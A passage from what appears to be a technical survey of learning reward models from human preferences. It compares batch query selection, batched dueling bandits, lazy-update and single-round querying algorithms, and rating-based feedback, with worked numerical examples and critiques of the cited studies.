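Suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of weights, users always answer according to their weights, and the program has to choose two of these queries:

| Query | First clip or second clip | Sets favouring the first clip | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fast car that drifts out of its lane, or a slow one that stays in it | 50 | 1.000 bits |
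| 2 | The same, but the fast car drifts slightly less | The same 50 and 2 more | 0.999 bits |
| 3 | A car that passes close to another, or one that swerves around it | 30, half of them among the 50 | 0.881 bits |

Queries 1 and 2 have the highest scores, but together they give only 1.12 bits, because the answer to one almost always reveals the answer to the other. Queries 1 and 3 give 1.88 bits. On average, query 1 alone would leave 50 sets of weights possible. Adding query 2 would reduce that to 48, while adding query 3 instead would reduce it to 29.

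A program that asks one query at a time avoids this mistake because it recalculates the scores after each answer. Once it has the answer to query 1, query 2's score drops to 0 or 0.24 bits. A program that builds a batch has to predict the overlap without any answers. Ideally, it would calculate the joint information in every possible batch, but there are about 2.25 × 10^16 ways to choose ten queries even from a shortlist of the 200 highest-scoring ones.

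### Building a varied batch

Greedy selection takes the queries with the highest scores, even if they are similar. In the example, these are queries 1 and 2. Medoid selection groups shortlisted queries with similar ψ into clusters, one for each place in the batch, and asks the most central query in each cluster. It would put queries 1 and 2 in one cluster and query 3 in another. A variant uses only queries on the outer edge of the shortlist, which tend to be further apart. Neither version uses the scores after making the shortlist.

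Successive elimination does use them. It finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with less information, and repeats this until ten remain. In the example, it would discard query 2 straight away.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, wanted a single formula for information and variety. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that makes varied sets more likely. To build one, the program calculates two numbers for every pair of queries i and j:

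S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j

Here q is a query's information score and S is the similarity of the pair, which has the same form as CoSpar's correlation between gaits, with σ as the length scale. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table L that belongs to its queries. For a batch of two, this is

L_11 × L_22 − L_12² = q_1² × q_2² × (1 − S_12²)

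Suppose the similarity is 0.99 between queries 1 and 2 and 0.2 between queries 1 and 3. The determinant is then about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second, so the DPP is 38 times as likely to choose the second, more varied pair. A designer can raise the scores to a higher power to give information more weight relative to variety.

Finding the most probable batch exactly is also impractical, so the program starts with the highest-scoring query and keeps adding whichever query gives the largest determinant.

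Greedy selection, successive elimination and this DPP method all keep the most informative query in the batch. Bıyık and Sadigh used this to prove that greedy selection and successive elimination with batches of ten need at most ten times as many queries to match the guarantee for asking one at a time. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, extended the proof to the DPP method. The proof assumes that the other nine queries contribute nothing, so it doesn't account for the benefit of variety and can't establish which method is best. It also applies only to volume removal. Bıyık notes that choosing queries step by step by mutual information has no comparable guarantee, although it works better in practice.

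### Sixty comparisons in six rounds

The 2024 simulations covered a robot arm, a car, a robot that tosses an object at baskets, a lunar lander and a swimming robot. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a rater who never made mistakes. With each method, the rater answered six batches of ten comparisons, or nine batches for the lunar lander, which has more features. The researchers scored the methods by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. An alignment of 1 means the program has learned the exact relative importance of every feature.

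The DPP method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest on the lunar lander. Greedy selection came last overall, which suggests that variety within the batch matters a great deal. The researchers also searched directly for the batch with the most joint information, but limited the search to the time taken by the slowest of the other batch methods. This search did worse than the DPP method on every task except the lunar lander, and worse than successive elimination on every task except driving, where the two were about equal.

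The table gives the average computing time per comparison, in seconds. The 2018 batch figures are for successive elimination.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batches of ten, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batches of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.5 | 36 | About 3 |
| Tossing | 149 | 3.9 | 46 | About 3 |
| Lunar lander | 177 | 4.1 | 69 | About 3 |
| Swimmer | 189 | 4.1 | 146 | About 3 |

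The batch figures are averages over ten comparisons. In 2024, a user would have waited about 30 seconds for a batch and then answered ten comparisons without a pause. Over 60 comparisons, the total wait with batches would be about three minutes for both driving and the swimmer. With one comparison at a time, it would be 36 minutes for driving and nearly two and a half hours for the swimmer.

Bıyık and colleagues varied the batch size on the driving task and found that larger batches reduced the computing time per query but made each query less informative. They suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the program learns most from the early answers.

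### Two versions that searched different spaces

Asking one question at a time should teach the program more per answer than asking in batches, since batching only takes information away from the program. It did so in a simple test where the program could set the features directly, but on the lunar lander and the tossing robot it taught the program less per answer than the batch methods. This is probably because the two versions searched for queries in different ways. The batch methods chose from a fixed list of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, while the one-at-a-time method designed each pair by adjusting the robot's actions, a search that seems to have settled on poor queries.

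Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may also bias the computing times. They argue that a one-at-a-time method would still be slow with the fixed list because it would have to score the whole list and update its distribution after every answer.

Their figures suggest that choosing one query at a time from the same list would take roughly 30 seconds per query. The quickest batch methods took nearly 30 seconds per batch, and greedy selection does little more than score the list and update the distribution, which would also be necessary for a single query. On the driving task, the one-at-a-time method took 36 seconds, so nearly all of the improvement comes from batching. On the swimmer it took 146 seconds, so the fixed list made selection roughly five times faster and batching made it a further ten times faster. Batching saves a lot of waiting, but the 2024 comparison exaggerates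 the saving on some tasks and probably understates how much more is learned from each answer when queries come one at a time.

### Ten people, 150 comparisons each

Ten people also taught the simulated car and the tossing robot, answering 150 comparisons for each in batches of ten. Successive elimination chose the queries. The car drove safely and sensibly after seven batches (70 comparisons), while the tossing robot needed about 100 comparisons. The researchers judged both results by watching the behaviour. None of the ten people used a one-at-a-time or random version, so the study shows that people can teach a robot this way, but not how much time or effort batches save them.

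The answers also show when several people can share a batch. When the researchers asked people to favor safe and efficient driving, most of the learned weights were similar, although one person preferred a collision to leaving the road. In the tossing task, where people could choose either basket, three preferred the nearer one and seven the farther one. Some of those seven would rather the robot throw too far than hit the nearer basket. Pooling these answers would have the same drawback as a majority vote among exoskeleton wearers.

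### Batches for neural reward models

These methods compare queries by hand-designed features, which neural reward models usually lack. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers rarely select batches for diversity because it takes so much computing. In *DUO* (2025), Feng, Jiang and colleagues found a way that takes less computing and added it to PEBBLE, the method that trains on stored trajectories. DUO filters queries first for being on-policy, then for uncertainty, and finally for diversity.

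DUO first selects trajectories that the current policy might still produce. For each stored trajectory, it sums the log probabilities that the current policy gives to the trajectory's actions. It never selects trajectories with a below-average total, and it is more likely to select the others the higher their total. QPA, the earlier method with the same aim, takes the most recent trajectories, whereas DUO can reuse an old one if the policy would still act that way.

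The program then cuts the selected trajectories into clips, pairs the clips and uses three reward networks to predict the winner of each pair. It drops pairs for which all three predict the same winner and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, a simple measure of ensemble disagreement.

Finally, it represents each remaining query by the predicted difference in reward between the two clips at every step. It groups similar queries into clusters and asks the user the one nearest the centre of each. The number of clusters depends on the data, so the batch size varies. Comparing predicted rewards makes sense because a robot can fall over in many ways that look different but are equally bad, and a filter based on appearance might keep them all. However, the predictions come from the reward model that the answers are meant to correct, so the filter may discard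 a query as a duplicate if the model has not yet learned what makes it different.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs each and a simulated rater. DUO had the best final result on five tasks. It finished slightly behind QPA on the running cheetah, and all the methods performed about equally well at opening a door by the end of training. There, DUO learned faster and used about 2,760 comparisons, while the others used nearly their whole budget. The paper's text lists that budget as 5,000 comparisons, but a figure shows 4,000.

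Part of this advantage comes from timing. DUO's last filter removes queries from each batch, so its budget lasts longer into training. When the researchers spread the other methods' queries over a similar period on the walking quadruped, all of them improved, though DUO still did best. Doubling the planned batch size made little difference to DUO's final performance on two tasks, probably because the filter removed the extra duplicates.

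In one test, a real user who knew the task taught a quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg, using 150 comparisons with each method. The DUO agent succeeded in all ten trials, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand. But the ten trials all used the same trained agent, so they give little evidence of how often such training would succeed.

### Planning every question in advance

A designer can also decide how often to ask each question before seeing any answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), did this for questions that each have several candidate answers. Their method, Dope, gives question i a share π_i of the queries and chooses the shares that maximise

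log det( Σ π_i A_i A_iᵀ )

The table A_i describes what question i can reveal about the weights. Its columns are the answers' features if raters score every answer, or the feature differences between each pair if they rank the answers, because a ranking shows only which answers are better. The DPP's determinant measures how much the queries in a batch differ, while the determinant here measures how precisely all the responses together would determine the weights. The latter is also much easier to maximise, because standard software can find the best shares.

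Suppose there are two weights and 100 questions, of which 99 reveal only the first weight and one reveals only the second. If the designer asks every question once, only one response concerns the second weight. If the question about the second weight gets a share p of the queries, the determinant is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Dope would therefore ask that question 50 times out of 100. Compared with asking every question once, this reduces the variance of the second weight's estimate to a fiftieth and roughly doubles the variance of the first.

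Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the same shares minimise the largest uncertainty across all the questions. A plan for d weights needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, even if there are millions to choose from. For 36 weights, the limit is 666.

For ratings with a constant amount of noise, planning the questions ahead is no worse by this measure than adapting them to the responses, because the uncertainty depends only on which questions the designer asks. A ranking of two answers, however, is more informative when they are close in quality. The designer does not know how close they are without knowing the weights, so Dope uses a worst-case estimate. The researchers also tried a version that adapts to the responses, but saw no improvement with two answers per question.

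They tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets of questions with answers from language models. On Nectar, which has five answers per question, Dope needed 150 rankings to order the answers as accurately as the best competing method did with 500. On a dataset from Anthropic with two answers per question, it needed 300 rankings, compared with 1,000 for the best competing method. One weaker method grouped the questions into clusters and asked only the central ones, much like medoid selection, so choosing varied questions was not enough by itself.

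The researchers simulated all of the rankings with the same formula that Dope assumes, and they measured how well Dope ordered the answers without training a policy. Dope's plan also covers only answers that exist when the designer makes the plan. If a policy later produces new behaviour, as DUO's robots do throughout training, the designer has to make a new plan and ask another round of questions.

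## How few rounds of questions are enough

Dope can submit all its questions in one round because they all exist in advance. A learner that finds its questions as it goes needs more rounds, but perhaps not one for every answer. Theorists have worked out how much a learner loses when it can collect answers only a few times. The simplest case is a choice among K fixed policies.

### Regret with a limited number of rounds

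In the dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, called arms, and sees which one a rater prefers. Here each arm is a policy. The best policy beats policy j with a fixed probability of ½ + ε_j, where ε_j is the gap. Comparing policies i and j adds (ε_i + ε_j) / 2 to the learner's regret. If the best policy beats both of them 70% of the time, each comparison adds 0.2. Comparing the best policy with itself adds nothing, so regret stops growing once the learner has eliminated the others.

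This measure suits search engines. An engine can merge two rankings into one list and treat clicks as votes. Every search is then a comparison, whether or not the engine has more to learn, so the total number of comparisons T is fixed and the aim is to give few people poor results. Many people search at the same moment, so the engine can't adjust after every click. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, therefore let the learner choose new comparisons only at the start of each of B rounds. Their simplest algorithm, PCOMP, works by elimination:

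1. It sets a growth factor q = T^(1/B).
2. In round r, it compares every pair of surviving policies q^r times.
3. It eliminates any policy that lost to another survivor by a clear margin in that round. The winner's share of the votes has to exceed ½ + √( ln(6TK²B) / (2q^r) ).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the survivors until it has used all T comparisons.

The required margin shrinks as the rounds grow, so early rounds eliminate only very weak policies. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

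3K × T^(1/B) × ln(6TK²B) × (sum of 1/ε_j over the other policies)

The factor T^(1/B) comes from having few rounds. The designer has to fix the size of each round without knowing the gaps. If a round is slightly too small to eliminate a bad policy, that policy takes part in the next round, which is q times as large. With fewer rounds, q has to be larger for the rounds to add up to T.

For a million comparisons, the factor is 1,000 with two rounds and about 2.7 with 14. The last two columns of the table show estimates of PCOMP's regret for eight policies, where the best beats each of the other seven equally often and those seven are equally good.

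| Rounds | T^(1/B) | Comparisons per pair in the first rounds | Regret if the best wins 70% | Regret if the best wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 100, then 10,000 | 49,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 2, 7, 19, 51 | 3,000 | 13,000 |

When the best policy wins 70% of the time, a few hundred comparisons per pair are enough to identify it, and the two-round schedule happens to suit this case. The three-round schedule does badly because its first round is too small and its second far too large. When the best policy wins only 55% of the time, the two-round schedule fails because 1,000 comparisons per pair are too few to eliminate any of the eight policies, so all of them stay in use for the rest of the million comparisons. The factor T^(1/B) describes the worst case over all possible gaps, so a designer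 who roughly knows the gaps can use fewer rounds than the theorem suggests.

No algorithm can avoid the factor entirely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with B rounds, there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times

K × T^(1/B) / (B² × ε_min)

where ε_min is the smallest gap. The division by B² weakens this bound quickly. For a million comparisons, T^(1/B) / B² is 250 with two rounds, 11 with three and only 0.3 with six. The bound is therefore strong evidence against using two or three rounds when the gaps are unknown, but weak evidence against six. About ln T rounds, or 14 here, are enough to bring the regret close to that of methods that adapt after every comparison.

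Sometimes the designer cannot choose the size of the rounds, for instance because raters work in booked sessions. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) covers this case for ordinary bandits, which score one option at a time. If no round is more than α times as large as all the earlier rounds combined, the paper's regret bound is proportional to α. A large round is therefore less risky late than near the start.

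### Comparing fewer pairs

PCOMP assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, a policy that beats each of the others more than half the time. Because it assumes so little, it compares every pair of surviving policies. With 100 policies, there are 4,950 pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number of pairs by assuming that the policies have a consistent order. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality limits this to 80%, which is 50% plus the 10 and 20 percentage points by which the first two win rates exceed 50%. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions and gives 78%.

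With such an order, the algorithm can compare each remaining policy with only a small random sample of "seeds". It picks each policy as a seed with probability 1/√K, so 100 policies give about 10 seeds and roughly 950 pairs to compare instead of 4,950. A good seed can eliminate most weak policies even if it isn't the best. If a policy turns out to be better than the seeds, the algorithm switches to comparing all pairs of remaining policies. This takes one more round and replaces the factor K in the regret bound with √K.

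Without a consistent order, the seeds are not a reliable standard for judging the other policies. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) introduces C2B, an algorithm that saves comparisons and needs only a Condorcet winner. At the start of each round, C2B counts how many others each policy has beaten with some confidence, and the policy with the most wins becomes the candidate. C2B compares each policy that the candidate has beaten with the candidate alone, and every other policy with all the survivors, so the Condorcet winner can still accumulate wins when another policy is the candidate. Once the Condorcet winner is the candidate and has beaten every other policy, 100 policies need only 99 pairs per round.

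With about ln T rounds, C2B reduces the regret bound from the order of K² log T to the order of K² log² K + K log T, so the part that grows with the number of comparisons, T, is proportional to K instead of K². This is what "asymptotically optimal" means here, and it matters most when T is very large. The bound also contains a term of T^(2/B) × K², where B is the number of rounds. With two rounds, this term is T × K², which makes the bound useless. On several real datasets, C2B with about ln T rounds did almost as well as algorithms that update after every comparison.

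### Waiting until the answers would add enough

A robot that learns by trial and error has no fixed list of policies to compare. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead assume, as in Bıyık's work, that quality is a weighted sum of d known features. Their basic algorithm fits the weights to the answers so far, then explores as CoSpar does, by drawing random weights near this estimate. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy for the drawn weights, and a rater compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The basic algorithm must wait for an answer at every iteration.

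Their improved algorithm, LRPO-OD, continues without answers and saves up pairs of trajectories. For each pair, it calculates the difference in features, x, and keeps a running table

V = λI + sum of x xᵀ over the pairs

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a starting value the designer chooses. As in Dope, the determinant of V measures how precisely the answers would determine the weights, and the program can calculate it before anyone answers. The program asks for answers when the determinant has grown by a factor of more than 1 + C since the last update. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call this a lazy update.

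Suppose there are two features, λ = 2 and C = 1, so the program waits for the determinant to more than double. The determinant starts at 2 × 2 = 4. If every pair differs by 1 in the first feature only, n pairs raise it to (2 + n) × 2. The first batch ends after three pairs, with a determinant of 10, the second after six more and the third after another 12. Each batch is twice as large as the last because each additional pair of the same kind raises the determinant by a smaller percentage. After these 21 pairs, another of the same kind would raise it by 4%, while a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature only would raise it by 50%, so new kinds of behaviour bring the next round forward.

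When a batch is complete, the program can skip some of its pairs. It repeatedly picks the pair that would raise the determinant most, and stops once the determinant reaches the value that asking about each pair once would have given. This is greedy D-optimal design, where "D" stands for determinant. Suppose a first batch contains nine pairs that differ in the first feature and one that differs in the second. Asking about each once would give a determinant of 11 × 3 = 33. Asking four times about one of the nine and four times about the tenth gives 6 × 6 = 36, so eight queries replace ten. Four answers about the same pair count as four only if they are independent, so they should come from different raters.

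The number of batches over T iterations is at most

d / ln(1 + C) × ln( 1 + T(LH)² / (λd) )

where LH is the largest possible length of a trajectory's total features. With d = 10, C = 1, λ = 2, T = 10,000 and features scaled so that LH = 1, this is 14.4 × ln(501), or about 90 batches. The average batch then holds about 110 pairs. The difference between two trajectories of length 1 can have a length of up to 2, and allowing for this raises the bound to about 110 batches.

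The number of iterations has little effect on the number of batches. A million iterations would need at most 156 batches, while 10,000 iterations with 100 features could need 567. Similarly, in *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (2023), the number of batches grows with the complexity of the problem but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. A designer can also cut the 90 batches to 27 by raising C to 9, but this multiplies the bound on regret, which is proportional to √(1 + C), by 2.2.

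An appendix to the LRPO-OD paper contains a tighter limit, which would be 54 batches in this example. Its proof requires the greedy selection to raise the determinant at least 58% above the target. But the selection stops as soon as the determinant reaches the target, so the limit of 90 is safer.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a program answering according to the true reward. Each run had 30 iterations of five trajectory pairs, so the basic algorithm asked for 150 comparisons. Over ten runs, the basic algorithm, a lazy version and LRPO-OD all performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. LRPO-OD did best and used considerably fewer comparisons than the other two. Human raters would be the slowest part of even this small task, since a run took just under three minutes and 150 comparisons at four seconds each would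 take ten. The task is too simple to show whether 90 batches would be enough for a walking robot.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first online method to allow parallel queries, even for dueling bandits. The bandit part of this claim is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had published work on batched dueling bandits three years earlier, and believed they were the first to study the batched version. But *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Arpit Agarwal and others on ranking from pairwise comparisons in a limited number of rounds. LRPO-OD adds a guarantee for agents that have to act in an environment to produce the trajectories that raters compare.

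### Collecting every trajectory before asking anyone

A single round is possible if the agent explores thoroughly beforehand. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, describe an algorithm called REGIME that keeps people out of the process until all the trajectories exist:

1. The agent explores without any reward and learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions.
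2. Using this model, the program looks for the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It repeats this until it has N pairs of policies.
3. The agent runs each pair of policies once.
4. Raters compare all N pairs of trajectories in parallel.
5. The program fits the reward weights and finds the best policy for them.

In the 2017 experiments, asking all the queries at the start worked badly, but the clips came only from an untrained policy. REGIME collects varied behaviour before asking any questions, so its single round can cover what a good policy would do. The collection is also reward-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on what the raters want. So the people who preferred different baskets for the tossing robot could all have judged the same pairs, and the program could have fitted separate weights for each person without running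 the robot again.

To come within a small error e of the best policy's value, REGIME needs a number of judgements proportional to κ²d² / e², leaving out logarithms and some other factors. The number of situations doesn't appear because the agent learns about the environment without human help. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which requires a comparison for every new pair, needs a number proportional to (S²Ad + κ²d²) / e² for S situations and A actions. With 100 situations, four actions, ten features and κ = 5, the numerators are 2,500 for REGIME and 402,500 for the earlier algorithm. With REGIME, the agent still has to run many more pairs than people judge, with a numerator of about 42,500.

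The factor κ measures how flat the link function becomes when one trajectory is much better than the other. For Bradley-Terry raters and a largest possible difference in quality of r, it is

κ = 2 + e^r + e^−r

The number of judgements in the guarantee grows with the square of 2 + e^r + e^(−r), where r is the largest possible difference in total reward between two trajectories. This factor is about 5 for r = 1, 22 for r = 3 and 150 for r = 5, so raising r from 3 to 5 multiplies the number of judgements by 46. The factor grows because raters almost always agree when the difference is large. Under the logistic model of their choices, they choose the better trajectory 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5, and votes this one-sided contain little information about whether the difference is 5 or 6. Longer trajectories increase the number of judgements further, because differences in reward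 can add up over more steps.

Zhan and colleagues suggest comparing single actions instead. The rater sees one situation and judges which of two actions would lead to a better outcome if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. If no single action can reduce the total reward by more than 1, κ stays at about 5, however long the task is. But the rater then has to know what perfect behaviour would achieve, which is much harder than judging a recorded result.

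REGIME also depends on finding the most different pair of policies in step 2. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that this kind of search is computationally intractable in general, even for small environments with known rules. They avoid it by drawing the weights at random. Both methods also require the designer to know the right features in advance. If raters care about something outside the list, such as noise, the reward model can't learn it from any number of rounds.

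### Adding new comparisons to an old dataset

Many projects start with comparisons someone else collected. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use such a dataset as the first round and then ask new questions one at a time. Their method, PSPL, takes into account that the original rater may have been unreliable.

Two numbers describe a rater's competence. The first, β, measures how decisively the rater chooses. If the rater thinks one trajectory is better by 0.5, they choose it 50% of the time with a β of 0, 73% with a β of 2, and 99% with a β of 10. The second number, knowledge, measures how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater judges by personal weights, which differ from the true ones by random errors. The standard deviation of these errors is 1 divided by the knowledge, so a knowledge of 50 means errors of about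 0.02. Repeating a question can average out a rater's indecision, but not the errors in their weights.

PSPL keeps one probability distribution over the reward weights and another over how the environment behaves. It first updates both with the old dataset, giving answers from an incompetent rater less influence. Then, in each episode, it draws two guesses of the weights and environment from these distributions and works out the best policy for each. The agent runs both policies once, a rater compares the trajectories, and PSPL updates the distributions. After K episodes, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable weights and environment.

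The aim is low simple regret, which measures how far the final policy falls short of the best one. It ignores bad trajectories during learning, so it suits a simulator better than an exoskeleton. For a fixed dataset, the bound on simple regret is roughly proportional to √(S²AH³ / K), where H is the number of steps in an episode. Quadrupling the number of new comparisons, K, therefore halves the bound. The old dataset reduces the bound further, by an amount that grows exponentially with the dataset's size.

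This second part of the guarantee is less convincing than the first. It depends on an upper bound on the old rater's error rate, and the printed formula gives a lower bound for less knowledgeable raters. With 1,000 old comparisons, ten features, a β of 10 and a smallest difference in quality of 0.1, the bound is 16% for a rater with a knowledge of 50 and 0.1% for a rater with a knowledge of 1. A reversed sign would explain this. The exponential term also doesn't depend on the number of situations, although a few hundred comparisons can hardly cover a very large environment.

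The experiments are better evidence that old comparisons help. Agnihotri and colleagues used two small simulated tasks, the mountain car and RiverSwim, in which an agent swims against a current. Final policies improved when the old dataset was larger, and when its rater was more decisive or knew the reward better. PSPL ended with lower regret than two earlier methods. Dueling posterior sampling is the fairer comparison because the other method could not use the old dataset. PSPL kept its lead when the researchers gave it the wrong competence values, although its results got worse as the error grew. This robustness matters because a designer can estimate a rater's decisiveness from the data but cannot reliably estimate one rater's knowledge.

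PSPL also did better than dueling posterior sampling at generating images. It started from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human comparisons, and treated the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture as a trajectory. Automated models, not people, scored the final images.

PSPL makes one new comparison per round, so it saves rounds only through the dataset it starts with. A designer could draw ten pairs of guesses and ask about them in parallel, as CoSpar can, but PSPL's guarantee does not cover this.

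### When preferences go round in a circle

Every method so far in this section assumes either a true reward or a policy that beats all the others. A group of raters' preferences may not satisfy either assumption. Suppose a third of the raters rank three policies A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores for the three policies can reproduce these votes, and PCOMP could eliminate all three.

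In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) instead look for a minimax winner, a mixture of policies that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, it uses each of the three policies a third of the time. If a true reward explains the votes, the minimax winner is the best policy.

Swamy and colleagues' direct method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), has no reward model. It keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and compares each new one with all of them. A trajectory that wins seven comparisons and loses three gets a reward of (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, which the program divides equally among its steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. In the batched form, the policy produces several trajectories and raters compare every pair, so ten trajectories take 45 comparisons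 in one round. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a single policy against its own trajectories is enough to approach the minimax winner.

The experiments compared SPO with a reward model updated throughout training, using ten runs per method and a program as the rater. With three options and circular preferences, SPO came very close to the minimax winner, while the reward model usually settled on one option. When the program always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO did at least as well as the reward model. When some answers were wrong at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out errors across many answers.

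Neither method had a limit on the number of queries, and SPO was not designed to reduce the number. With a queue of 100, a run of 10,000 trajectories requires a million judgements. Parallel raters could answer the 100 queries about each trajectory at once, but training would still have to pause for answers 10,000 times.

### Fewer rounds can take more judgements

Limiting rounds does not by itself reduce the number of judgements. In the batched bandit problem, T stays the same however many rounds there are. LRPO-OD needs few rounds, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that keeping regret on the order of √T requires the number of queries to grow in proportion to T in the worst case. D-optimal design can save queries on easier problems, as it did on the cart.

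REGIME's bound on the number of judgements needed to find a good policy with a single round of questions is proportional to κ²d². Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound proportional to κd³ for a version of their algorithm that asks at every iteration. With ten features (d = 10), κ²d² is smaller if κ is 5, and κd³ is smaller if κ is 22. Both bounds are upper limits that leave out different constants, so comparing them doesn't show which method would need fewer judgements in practice.

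All these guarantees also assume that answers are independent and that the probability of each answer stays fixed. A person who sees the same two clips 1,000 times will mostly repeat the first answer, and an exoskeleton wearer's preferences may change during the session. Large batches are therefore most useful with many raters and fresh trajectories for each comparison.

Using fewer rounds can cost more. Suppose the best of the eight policies wins 70% of the time and the designer stops paying raters once it is the only one left. The 14-round schedule usually reaches that point in six or seven rounds, with about 18,000 judgements, while the three-round schedule takes two rounds and about 283,000 judgements. At the rate Christiano and colleagues estimated, $36 for 5,000 answers, the judgements cost roughly $130 and $2,000 respectively. If each round takes a day, the three-round schedule saves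 four or five days for an extra $1,900.

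## What raters are shown, from single ratings to groups of trajectories

In most of the methods so far, a rater sees two trajectories and says which is better. A designer can also ask raters to rate a single trajectory, collect scores while the agent acts, link comparisons in a chain, or put dozens of clips on one screen. The choice affects how fast raters can answer and how easily they can share the work.

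### Rating one clip at a time

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The rater watches one clip of a second or two and gives it a rating. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that every clip so far has been bad.

To learn from ratings, the program matches each rating class to a range of predicted rewards. It rescales the reward model's predictions so that the lowest-scoring clip gets 0 and the highest gets 1. It then sorts the clips by prediction and sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the rater put in it. If a rater called four clips out of ten "bad", the first boundary lies halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest predictions. The boundaries therefore differ between harsh and lenient raters.

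For a clip with rescaled prediction R, the probability of class i, which lies between boundaries B_i and B_(i+1), is proportional to

exp( −k × (R − B_i) × (R − B_(i+1)) )

The number k is larger for a more consistent rater. The product of the two brackets is negative only for the class whose boundaries R lies between, so that class gets the highest probability. Suppose the boundaries are 0.4 and 0.8, k is 10 and the predicted R is 0.2. The predicted probabilities are then 83% for "bad", 17% for "neutral" and 0.5% for "good". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class the rater chose, which is 0.19 for "bad", 1.79 for "neutral" and 5.39 for "good".

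*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this loss ignores the order of the classes, and adds a second loss that treats ratings as numbers. The objection seems overstated, because in the example the loss is three times as large for a rating two classes away as for a rating one class away.

A more serious problem is that the loss doesn't distinguish between clips in the same class. White and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with ratings and refining the reward model with comparisons later. Under their formula, the lowest class is most probable at 0 and the highest class at 1. They describe every class as most probable in the middle of its range, but this is roughly true only of the middle classes.

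### Ratings against comparisons

Twenty people new to the tasks each taught a simulated robot twice, once with ratings and once with comparisons, in random order. Seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a snake-like robot to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each session lasted 30 minutes.

On average, people gave 14.0 ratings a minute (one every 4.3 seconds) but only 8.7 comparisons (one every 6.9 seconds). Since a comparison involves two clips, people spent less time per clip when comparing. The difference in time per answer was largest on the cheetah, where comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings because many pairs looked alike. People also found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. This goes against the usual assumption that comparisons are easier for people, which *Reward Learning from Multiple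 Feedback Types* (2025) gives as the reason they are so widely used.

The cheetahs and swimmers that learned from ratings performed about as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better. Ratings had a clearer lead when White and colleagues averaged only the best three of the seven participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because they chose those participants by their results. For the backflip, which has no standard score, they compared videos of the best policies and preferred the one learned from ratings.

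The study did not test the main argument for ratings, that an answer with several classes carries more information than a comparison. The participants could choose between only two classes, so a rating gave at most one bit, the same as a comparison. With five classes, a rating could give up to 2.3 bits. One of the researchers tried two to eight classes on the cheetah, with three runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, perhaps because it is hard to give eight classes distinct meanings. With simulated ratings, more classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one.

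These results also seem to conflict with the 2017 experiments, in which exact scores worked worse than comparisons on simulated robots. The difference may arise because White's reward model has to predict only the right class, not an exact score.

Ratings are easy to collect in parallel because each clip can go to a different person. Suppose a designer collects ratings for 100 clips in one round, and 20 fall into each of five classes. The ratings show which clip is better in 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, since those pairs contain clips from different classes. These comparisons are valid only if "good" means the same thing across raters and over time.

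### When people use different scales

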